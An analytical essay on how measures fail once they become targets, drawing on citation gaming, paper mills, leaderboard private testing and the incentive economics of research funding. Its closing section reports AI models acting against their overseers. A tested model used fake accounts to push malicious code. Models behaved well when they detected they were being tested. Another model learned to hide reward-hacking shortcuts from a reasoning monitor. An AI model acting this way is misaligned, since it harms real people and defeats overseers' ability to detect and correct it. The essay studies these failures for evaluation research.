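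Some gaming is still possible, since people can add names to a paper as a favour. The decline also persisted when Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors, so giant collaborations were only an extreme form of a broader change. Awards are also a proxy and may favour famous people. But on this evidence, the h-index failed largely because researchers began to work under conditions in which nobody had tested it. The failure was therefore mainly extremal, and would have happened even if physicists had ignored their own h-indices.

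### Self-citation after Italy's reform

Italy is a clearer test because its rules changed at a known time. A 2010 law required candidates for associate or full professor to obtain national accreditation first. In the sciences, the accreditation rules of June 2012 used three indicators: journal articles, citations and a version of the h-index, with self-citations counted in full. At first, candidates normally had to beat two of the three medians for professors already at the rank they wanted.

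*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) compared Italy with the other ten members of the G10 (which has eleven members) on "inwardness", the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with at least one author in that country. This measure captures both self-citation and "citation clubs", whose members cite one another. Between 2000 and 2008, inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points in Italy and by an average of 1.2 in the other countries. Between 2008 and 2016, it rose by 8.3 points in Italy and 3.6 in the others. If the whole difference in the later period were due to gaming, it would amount to roughly one in every 20 citations to Italian papers.

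International collaboration also raises inwardness, because a citation from either partner's country then counts as internal. But Baccini and colleagues found no unusual growth in Italy's collaboration, which remained low. Italian researchers might also have moved into narrower specialties, where they would have fewer other people to cite. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but think it unlikely that researchers in most fields would have done so at the same time and only in Italy. The rules could still have caused the divergence even though it began around 2010, slightly before they were introduced, because the study assigns each citation to the year of the cited paper. A researcher who started citing their own 2010 papers more in 2013 would raise the figures for 2010.

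The pattern across fields doesn't match the accreditation incentive very well. The accreditation rules did not use citation counts in economics, yet Italy's inwardness still rose more than any other country's in that field. In physics, where citations did count, Italy's increase was not the largest. Economists may have responded to the separate national assessment of research, which also relied partly on citations, or picked up habits from colleagues.

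Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, criticize the inwardness indicator for this and other reasons. They instead tracked 15,037 individual professors in fields that did use citations, and counted a self-citation only when a professor cited their own paper, not when a coauthor did. In one published ranking that also counted coauthors' citations, 92 percent of an Italian researcher's citations appeared to be self-citations. The true figure was below 25 percent, because she had written nearly all her papers with a colleague who cited himself often.

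Self-citations per paper rose 15 percent, from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. After Abramo and colleagues controlled for the number of papers a professor could cite, the number of coauthors, whether any coauthors were foreign, and specialization, the increase was 9.5 percent. These ordinary factors therefore seem to explain about a third of the raw rise. The rest is roughly one additional self-citation for every six papers. This remaining increase was widespread, with very few extreme cases, and it varied with how much a professor stood to gain from accreditation.

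That variation is better evidence of a response to the rules than the average increase is, because self-citation may have been growing in other countries too. But it doesn't prove that the new citations were improper, since, as Abramo and colleagues point out, professors who expected an evaluation may have become more careful to credit their own relevant work. A referee who checked the additional citation in one paper out of six might have found it reasonable.

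Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that many Italian researchers each adjusted their citations slightly to suit the rules. These changes can cancel out, as they do when both teams report the best of 20 runs. The evaluation agency recalculates the thresholds for each round, so they presumably rise if everyone cites themselves more. Members of the accreditation and hiring committees must also pass bibliometric thresholds, so they have the same reason to raise their own numbers.

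### Papers and citations for sale

Paper mills are businesses that write manuscripts and sell places on the author list. *BuyTheBy* (2026) presents a dataset of 18,710 of their advertisements, with 51,812 dated prices. It also cites a 2025 investigation that found authorship prices between $20 and $1,500. A 2024 investigation it cites found that a mill had offered an editor $3,000 for each of the mill's papers accepted by that editor.

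The paper mill trade combines both adversarial cases. Buyers are mostly responding to a reward, since they need publications to get a post or a promotion. Sellers want money and have no stake in the research, so they fit adversarial misalignment. Some journals also have their own aims. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the shift to very large journals funded by author fees. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) found that problematic papers cluster in a few journals, and notes that some journals put quantity before quality control. People connected to mills may impersonate well-known scholars to get onto editorial boards.

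Nobody knows how large the paper-mill trade is. According to *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026), the medical journal *The BMJ* published a screen of 2,647,471 cancer papers in January 2026. A program trained on 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87 percent, because their text resembled known mill products. This figure could overstate fraud because the program was 91 percent accurate, though *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* treats it as a conservative lower bound. If the program misclassifies 9 percent of both honest and fake papers, it would flag about 238,000 papers even if all of them were honest. At that error rate, about 1 percent of the screened papers would be fake. If it wrongly flags only 4 percent of honest papers and catches 86 percent of fakes, the true share would be about 7 percent. The people who ran the screen warned that a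 flag is not a finding of misconduct.

Citations are easier to manufacture in bulk. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) describes accounts on a networking site for researchers that have posted several papers a month since 2022. Most are preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed, and their coauthors do not seem to exist. Many contain little more than loosely connected bullet points and a short reference list that favours a few authors. These patterns are very hard to explain by larger teams or new research habits.

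Bought or traded citations do more damage in fields where papers normally receive few. In Fire and Guestrin's data, the typical 2009 paper on group presentations, a topic in algebra, had 2 citations after five years, while the typical paper on genetic recombination had about 50. Ten purchased citations would multiply the algebra paper's count by six but raise the genetics paper's by only a fifth. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* makes the same point about mathematics in general, where a few people trading citations can distort whole rankings.

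Subtler citation trading is hard to distinguish from ordinary collaboration, because colleagues who work on the same problem have good reasons to cite each other. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free tool that counts how many of a researcher's citations come from outside their circle of coauthors and colleagues. Alam warns that a large share from inside the circle is not a sign of poor work and that nobody should use the scores for hiring, promotion or funding. If committees did use them, researchers who trade citations would have a reason to find partners outside their circle.

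AI could make all of this easier. *Position* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce as many fraudulent papers in a day as a human-run paper mill does in a year. This forecast is plausible given how much legitimate work such agents already do.

### A limit on submissions

The same tools help honest researchers write more, which makes a surge in papers hard to interpret. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions about doubled over the first eight years, then about doubled again in two. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that from October 1 each submitter could post only two new papers a month. It calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI, and does not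 accuse prolific authors of cheating.

The limit applies to whoever uploads the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations can get around it by taking turns uploading, so a group of ten could still post 20 papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported about 42,000 new papers in October.

That figure does not prove evasion, because the cap affects only people who would have posted more than two papers, and the total can rise when more people submit. Finding out whether groups have begun to take turns would require checking whether the same author lists now appear under different submitters. Even that check would not distinguish a laboratory with six sound papers ready in October from one with six empty papers.

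### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In machine learning, the best-of-20 problem has occurred on Chatbot Arena, a prominent public ranking of AI models. Anyone can enter a question, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. If one model leads another by 17 points, voters prefer it about 52 percent of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately before choosing one to release, and that the scores of the others never appeared. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.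 Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, as they acknowledge.

To see how much luck could affect a score, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. They also simulated the advantage of testing versions privately. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

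LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that the simulation shows nothing about the real ranking, because the result depends on a spread between versions that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new users voted on the released model. It also notes that the two copies' margins of error overlap.

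LMArena is right about the simulation, and right that the two copies differ only by chance. But a company exploits chance when it reports its best result. The margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 11 points per score. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high, which is more than the gap that contained four other models. This is far below 100 points, and more votes per version would reduce it further, but it could still decide which model ranks first on launch day. LMArena has since promised that, if a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in.

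Fresh votes remove the luck but not the effect of choosing whichever version Arena's voters like best. LMArena regards that effect as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true to the extent that pleasing these voters is the same as being useful. Singh and colleagues also trained models on Arena data. As they used more of it, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that scores on the Arena itself would rise. The objection is fair, but seeing little improvement on other tasks is still a reason to suspect that some of what companies learn from the Arena helps only on similar tests.

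The two sides also disagree about whether this was gaming, and the number of private tests isn't enough to establish what the companies intended. Developers normally finish with several candidate versions and have to choose one. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider can use it, and that large laboratories submit more models because they develop more. Singh and colleagues believe that only certain providers knew they could test many versions.

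The software developer Simon Willison thinks the operators' response skipped the most interesting point, that companies can hide the scores of the versions they reject. Readers who knew that a new score was the best of 27 could estimate how much of it was luck and discount that part. If they see only the winning score, they can't tell it from one that a small laboratory got with its only attempt.

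## When a targeted measure keeps working

Some measures have stayed useful after people began to compete on them, although Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions. For example, the image test sets that machine-learning researchers reused for years still ranked methods reliably. Campbell also knew of indicators that people used without corrupting them.

### Indicators that resisted corruption

Campbell thought that the US census and the cost-of-living index seemed "relatively immune to distortion", and urged his colleagues to study the institutions behind them. The census is a poor example of a targeted measure that keeps working, because people had had little reason to corrupt it. Political decisions already depended on the cost-of-living index, so it is a better example.

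Campbell doesn't explain why the index held up. One likely reason is that the people who gain from a high figure don't produce it. Workers whose wages are tied to the index may want it to rise, but government statisticians collect the prices. The police, in contrast, kept the only record of the complaints that their clearance rate depended on.

He also noted that an outside evaluator had exposed corruption in Texarkana, and that the teachers' union acted as watchdog over a later teaching contract in Seattle. The union may well have disliked the contractors, but a biased watchdog can still be useful as long as it gains nothing from a high score.

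He also suggested that evaluators should refuse to judge individuals and judge only policies. He thought this was morally right, but admitted it was also "cowardice", because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. On this advice, a funder could use citation counts to compare two grant schemes but not two applicants.

Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would help, but noted that Ridgway doubted it. Using several does protect well against luck, because averaging four indicators with equally large, independent errors cuts the error in half. But it offers little protection against a trick that raises several indicators at once. Under Italy's accreditation rules, for instance, a single self-citation could raise both the citation count and the h-index.

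### Dividing effort between two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their motivating example was a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

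Imagine a researcher with 10 hours a day who spends m hours on writing papers, which the department counts, and u hours on checking results and thinking about what they mean, which it doesn't. Both are essential, so let the value of the work be

V = √(m × u).

| Hours on papers | Hours on the rest | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The department sees only the first column. If its researchers start at 2 hours, a reward for papers that moves them to 5 does some good. If the reward moves them from 5 hours to 9, the count nearly doubles while the value falls from 5 to 3. For small changes,

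percentage change in V ≈ ½ × (percentage change in m + percentage change in u),

so the reward does harm once it cuts the unmeasured hours by a larger percentage than it adds to the measured ones. Longer working days can make up for a bad split, but only at a high price. Someone who spends nine tenths of the day on papers would have to work 16.7 hours to produce a value of 5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they put in some hours for a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide them. The researcher is therefore happy to follow the department's request for a 5/5 split. But if the department adds any reward for papers, however small, a researcher who cares only about pay and effort will spend every hour on papers, and the value falls to 0. When the unmeasured task is essential, it is best not to reward the measured one at all, even if the department can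 count papers perfectly.

They also consider less extreme cases. If we ignore errors in the measurement, their formula for the best reward per hour of measured work comes to

reward = Bₘ − d × Bᵤ,

where Bₘ and Bᵤ are the values of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that people give up for each extra measured hour. Let both kinds of work be worth 1 per hour. If an extra hour on papers displaces half an hour of checking, the best reward is 0.5, and if it displaces a full hour, the best reward is 0. If the unmeasured work is worth more than that, the best reward can even be negative, so that the department should pay people to write less.

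### When the tasks support each other

In the same formula, d is negative if writing papers makes the other work easier, for example by showing the author what to check. At d = −0.5, the best reward rises to 1.5, which is more than the papers are worth by themselves.

Measured work can also contribute to the unmeasured aim directly. Say that each hour spent on a paper adds as much understanding as k hours of study, so the value becomes

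V = √(m × (u + k × m)).

If k is 0.2, a researcher who spends all 10 hours on papers produces 4.5 instead of 0. If k is 0.5, the result is 7.1, the highest possible, so the department can reward papers as strongly as it likes. Solved problems may have remained a good measure for mathematicians for so long because k was high. A mathematician who submits an AI-generated proof without reading it has a k of 0, so a reward that used to be safe becomes harmful.

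Researchers who care about the unmeasured work also limit the damage. Suppose the reward is worth 1 unit per hour spent on papers, and the researcher gets *a* units of satisfaction from each unit of V. At *a* = 0, the researcher spends all 10 hours on papers. At *a* = 1, the researcher spends 8.5 hours on papers and 1.5 on the unmeasured work, and V is 3.5. At *a* = 2, the hours are 7.2 and 2.8, and V is 4.5.

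Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food restaurants as evidence that employers understand the problem. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. In their model, the difference arises because an owner loses money if the restaurant's reputation or equipment deteriorates, whereas a manager on commission could neglect both. A laboratory that will spend the next ten years building on its own results is in a similar position to the owner.

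They also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong reward and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A field could pay some people for each dataset they verify and give others a salary to think. But the division does harm when people learn to do one kind of work by doing the other. It also requires an employer to design the jobs, and no single employer does that for a research community.

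### Australia's payment per paper

Australian universities provide something close to a test. They began reporting their publications to the government in 1993, and in 1995 the government added publication counts to the formula for part of their research funding. *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler, 2004) reports that a journal article brought a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 3,307 dollars in 2002. The formula counted an article in *Nature* the same as one in an obscure journal.

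Butler divided the journals in the Science Citation Index into four groups by how often other researchers cited their papers. She then calculated the universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
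| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

A similar turning point appeared in nearly all fields of university research, but not in hospitals, government research agencies or the national research organization CSIRO, where the formula did not apply. Butler also checked other explanations and found that colleges that had recently become universities accounted for less than a third of the additional papers, and that staff numbers had grown no faster than before.

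In an earlier article, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler had drawn the stronger conclusion that the impact of Australian research had declined. The article became a standard warning against paying for papers. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected that conclusion. They found that both the output and the quality of Australian research had increased, and that evidence of a decline was hard to find even when they reconstructed Butler's data. They argue that any effect of the funding on quality was positive.

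### What each side's data can show

Part of the dispute may be about what to count. Suppose a university has 100 papers in strong journals, cited 10 times each, and 100 in weak journals, cited once each. If the first group grows by 28 percent and the second doubles, total citations rise from 1,100 to 1,480, but the average per paper falls from 5.5 to 4.5. Some of Butler's readers saw her figures as good news because Australia had gained ground in the best journals too. She replied that the government had meant to reward quality, and that a count of papers doesn't measure it.

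This can't be the whole explanation, because her critics say the average rose as well. But Butler used a relative measure of impact, which, according to Gareev and Peker (2023) in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, divided Australia's share of the world's citations by its share of the world's papers. A country's average can rise while this ratio falls, if other countries improve faster. Gareev and Peker also report that Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, tried to reconcile the two sides and thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims.

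Gareev and Peker's own data cover Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions that published more per researcher tended to have a smaller share of their papers in top journals, as Butler would expect, but their papers generally had more citations relative to their field, as her critics would expect. These are correlations from another country, so they can't establish what happened in Australia, but they do show that two common indicators of quality can give opposite results.

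Timing is a more serious problem for the claim of decline. In Butler's 2003 article, Australia fell from sixth to tenth in a ranking of countries by citation impact between 1988 and 1993, before the government had paid for any papers. Butler blames a growing "culture of evaluation", which is broader than the formula and harder to date. One reply to the dispute, by D. Hicks, was about how hard it is to identify the year a policy takes effect. Butler's five-year windows make this harder, since the 1991–95 window contains only one year in which publications counted towards funding.

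The critics' longer data series can show that quality rose after 1995, but not what would have happened without the formula. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, notes that other things changed at the same time, and that a causal claim also needs evidence of how the policy reached individual researchers and changed what they did. The lack of such evidence matters here because the payments were small. In 1996 the publication count determined roughly 0.6 percent of the universities' block grants, and Central Queensland University later complained that it spent more on collecting and verifying its publications than it earned from them. The incentive may have been stronger inside universities that used the same counts to divide money among departments.

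Butler's comparison with hospitals and government laboratories is decent evidence that something specific to universities led them to publish more, especially in weaker journals. Neither side has shown that the formula made Australian research better or worse. The additional papers may have displaced better work, or they may have been modest results that researchers would otherwise have left unpublished. Both sides also judge quality by citations, which are themselves a proxy.

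### Norway's weighted count

Norway designed its system with the Australian experience in mind. From 2005 it paid universities for publications but sorted journals and publishers into two levels. Schneider's *Publications or Citations* explains that the upper level contained the leading outlets, which together publish about a fifth of the work in a field, and that publications there earned more points. The system also divided each paper's points by its number of authors, so a university gained nothing by adding names to its papers.

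Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared the two countries in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (2016). According to *Science of science*, they found that Norway's output grew without a shift to weaker journals or a fall in impact. Van den Besselaar and Sandstrom objected in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the 2016 article's evidence contradicted its conclusion that the Norwegian model had performed better.

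Even in Schneider's favourable account, Norway's citation impact rose only a little, though its international output rose considerably. The government had mainly wanted more international publishing, so by its own standard the target largely worked. In terms of the 10-hour example, Norway may have started nearer to 2/8 than to 5/5.

### Conditions for survival

These cases suggest that a measure can survive as a target if raising it honestly costs less than faking it. Faking costs whatever the trick itself costs plus the risk of being caught, so people who care only about their own costs will be honest if

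honest cost < cost of the trick + chance of detection × loss if detected.

Suppose an honest paper takes 400 hours of work, a bought one costs 40 hours' income, and being caught would cost the buyer another 5,000 hours' income. If the chance of detection is 2 percent, buying costs 140 hours' income on average, so it is a better deal than doing the work. At 10 percent the average rises to 540, and honest work is the better deal. Which option is better can change even if the rules don't, because honest progress usually gets harder as a field uses up its easy results, and new tools can make cheating cheaper.

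A better design can make gaming a measure as much work as improving what it is meant to measure. In the arithmetic example from Texarkana, the contractors drilled the children on the test's 50 questions out of a possible 1,000. If an outsider had drawn a fresh 50 at random on test day, only 2 or 3 of the drilled questions would have appeared on average. To be sure of a high score, the contractors would have had to teach all 1,000, which amounts to teaching arithmetic.

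Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses randomization, secrecy, diverse measures, and choosing the measure only after people have done the work. A hiring committee could combine some of these by announcing that it will closely read two papers drawn at random from each candidate's list. A candidate who listed 10 sound papers and 30 empty ones would have only a 6 percent chance that both papers drawn were sound, and would do better to submit only the 10 sound ones. Manheim warns that secret criteria can seem unfair and undermine trust, and that people learn less from a reward when they can't tell what earned it. Manheim also recommends that before designers introduce a measure, they try to imagine how people will game it.

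Detection requires an independent checker. The Australian government made universities prove that the journals they listed used peer review, and after a sample audit it cut the eligible types of publication from 22 to 4. That made it harder to claim papers that didn't qualify. But an auditor who confirms that a paper exists and that referees approved it has no reason to reject a trivial one. Such an audit may be enough for a cost-of-living index, since recording prices doesn't change them much. Researchers choose their projects partly by what will count, so someone also has to read their work.

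The score must also stay within the range where people have tested it. A funder could pay the same for every AI assistant that scores above 350 on the 500 questions, so that no team would have a reason to push past the tested scores. The funder would then need another way to choose among the good assistants. Alternatively, the funder could pay for a new comparison with real users each time a team sets a new record.

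None of this protects a measure from ordinary luck, and the conditions rest on a few cases, not on a tested theory.

### Whether the law can be wrong

People who believe in Goodhart's law can explain any outcome. If a measure fails after it becomes a target, they can count that as confirmation. If it keeps working, they can say that nobody really treated it as a target, that the pressure was too weak, or that it will fail eventually. Used this way, the law fits every possible result, so we can't use it to predict whether a measure will fail.

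This charge doesn't apply to Strathern's wording if we take it literally and decide beforehand what a good measure has to do, but the wording is then false. If a good benchmark is one that ranks methods in the order they would have on new data, the image test sets remained good benchmarks. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse, so a single measure that keeps working doesn't refute him. To test his claim, someone would have to list the measures that became targets over some period, without knowing how they turned out, and count the failures. The usual collections of examples can't replace such a count, because people rarely write about indicators that caused no trouble.

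Campbell's version is more testable because he claimed that corruption grows with use. Researchers could compare places that attach different stakes to the same indicator to see whether it is corrupted more often where the stakes are higher. They would need independent evidence about the aim, such as the awards that Koltun and Hafner compared with the h-index, and a comparison group, such as the hospitals in Butler's study.

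The four mechanisms make sharper predictions than the slogan does, and each could turn out to be wrong in a particular case:

- If a failure is regressional, the top scorers should lose the most on a retest (as they did not on the new ImageNet pictures), even if nobody knew that the score mattered.
- If it is extremal, the proxy should still work for people with ordinary scores.
- If it is causal, the proxy should still work for those who did nothing to raise it.
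- If it is adversarial and comes from a reward, the behaviour should decline after the reward ends, unless people have internalized the measure or another institution still rewards it.

Norway now offers a test of the last of these. According to Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024), the government removed publication points from university funding from 2025. If the points had been driving the growth in papers, Norwegian output should now grow more slowly than output in similar countries that kept their incentives. The recent surge in AI-assisted papers will make any difference harder to see, but it affects those countries too.

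## Which failures apply to alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Counting Norwegian papers shows whether researchers publish less without a reward, but there is not yet a comparable way to tell how many AI systems have the right goals. Alignment researchers therefore depend heavily on proxies, which are unusually hard to check in their field.

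### What sets alignment apart

People disagree about what solving alignment would take, and the verdict on Anthropic in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) depends on the answer. If alignment mainly requires operational excellence and people who care about safety, Anthropic has some operations to fix but can probably succeed. If it requires much more than that, the same work looks badly inadequate. Two people could therefore agree on everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about whether it is on course.

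Researchers may also not know until late whether alignment work has succeeded. A system with the wrong goals might behave well while it is too weak to gain from behaving badly, and once it is strong enough, they may discover the problem too late to fix it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

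Many of those companies also build and sell the models they measure. Outsiders usually need a company's permission to see the evidence for its claims.

Finally, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without the safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models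 behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected the test.

The test results alone can't settle this. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction r of its tests and behaves well in all of those, and misbehaves in a fraction b of the rest. Then

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × b.

Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a share b of the rest. If r is 0 and b is 21 percent, the observed rate of misbehavior is 21 percent, about the same as for Mythos 5. A newer model might misbehave in only 2 percent of tests because training has reduced b to 2 percent, or because r has risen to 90 percent while b has stayed at 21 percent. In real use, if neither kind of model mistakes its situation for a test, the first would misbehave in 2 percent of cases and the second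 in 21 percent.

The failure is adversarial if a model behaves well in tests to protect some aim of its own, and causal if training merely rewarded good behaviour in settings that looked like tests.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

*Safetywashing* (2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put every test on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they treated it as each model's general capability. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

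In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
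| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The top four safety benchmarks were therefore at least as strongly correlated with general capability as a typical capability test was. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a capability gain as a safety gain, whether or not they mean to mislead.

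They give a clear example from calibration, which is about whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. If a model is always equally confident,

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

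A weak model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24. A stronger model that is 95 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, but its score is 0.0925, which is lower and therefore better. Anyone who compares their calibration by Brier score will conclude that the overconfident model is better calibrated. Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent for Brier scores but only 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

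This is causal failure, with general capability as a shared cause of the score and of part of the aim. A more capable system makes fewer accidental mistakes, which is a real gain in safety, but as Ren and colleagues note, it can also do more harm in the wrong hands. Suppose a benchmark score is

U = 0.8C + 0.6S,

where C is general capability, S is the specific safety property that the benchmark is meant to capture, and the two are independent with standard deviations of 1. The correlation between U and C is then 80 percent. A developer who trains a larger model and raises C by 2 gains 1.6 points without changing S. A safety team that improves S by a full standard deviation gains only 0.6. If funders reward the score, they will mostly reward larger models.

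The evidence is good but not conclusive, because Ren and colleagues compared existing models rather than running an experiment. The benchmarks were about as closely correlated with the computing power used in training, which supports the causal account, since developers choose how much to use. But developers who use more may also do more safety training. The sample is also small. With 26 models, the 62 percent correlation they found for Chatbot Arena is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 30 and 80 percent. Some of the models were also close relatives, which adds to the uncertainty.

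A benchmark's creators can't prevent its misuse by warning against it. The BBQ benchmark asks questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. In the unambiguous version, the text states the answer, and BBQ's creators included it to check ordinary question answering. Scores on the unambiguous version had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, compared with −37.3 percent for the ambiguous version. Ren and colleagues found that developers such as Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the unambiguous score as a safety result.

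### What the 2025 review found

*Safetywashing* covered models that are now old, but the problem it described is not limited to them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They searched 46,114 conference papers, and 29 expert reviewers assessed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. About 8 percent of these benchmarks concerned alignment.

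Of the 445 benchmark papers, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so about 59 percent of the papers had either a contested definition or none. Alignment benchmarks were particularly likely to target something contested, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

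Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately for any skill that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and adjusting the score. In the formula above, this means subtracting 0.8C from U, which leaves only the part due to S. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) develops the statistical side of this with two old criteria from psychology. Tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). For instance, two honesty tests should correlate more with each other than with a mathematics test. Many of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied would fail the second criterion.

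The review also suggests that regressional failure is common in this research, since only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 versions of its safety training in 43 runs each, as many as AISI used. If none of the versions has any effect and the model misbehaves 20 percent of the time, the version with the best result will by chance show misbehaviour in only about 4 runs on average, or 9 percent, and the laboratory would think it had more than halved the problem.

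### Shortcuts that a model admits

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model asked to write a program might tailor its code to the tests it expects instead of solving the general problem. If this shortcut is mentioned in the reasoning, a person or a monitoring program can notice it. This gives researchers another proxy, the number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, which stands in for the number taken.

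In October 2026 Google described a case in which this proxy failed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But solutions with the typical features of a shortcut became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

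Let the model take 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and assume that their number grew by the same 26 percent as the suspicious features:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |

On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, and the number it mentioned fell by only 10 percent. Its use of the vocabulary fell by 61 percent, so it had presumably also begun to mention shortcuts more briefly or in other words. A researcher who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement, even though the number of shortcuts rose by a quarter and the number left unmentioned quadrupled.

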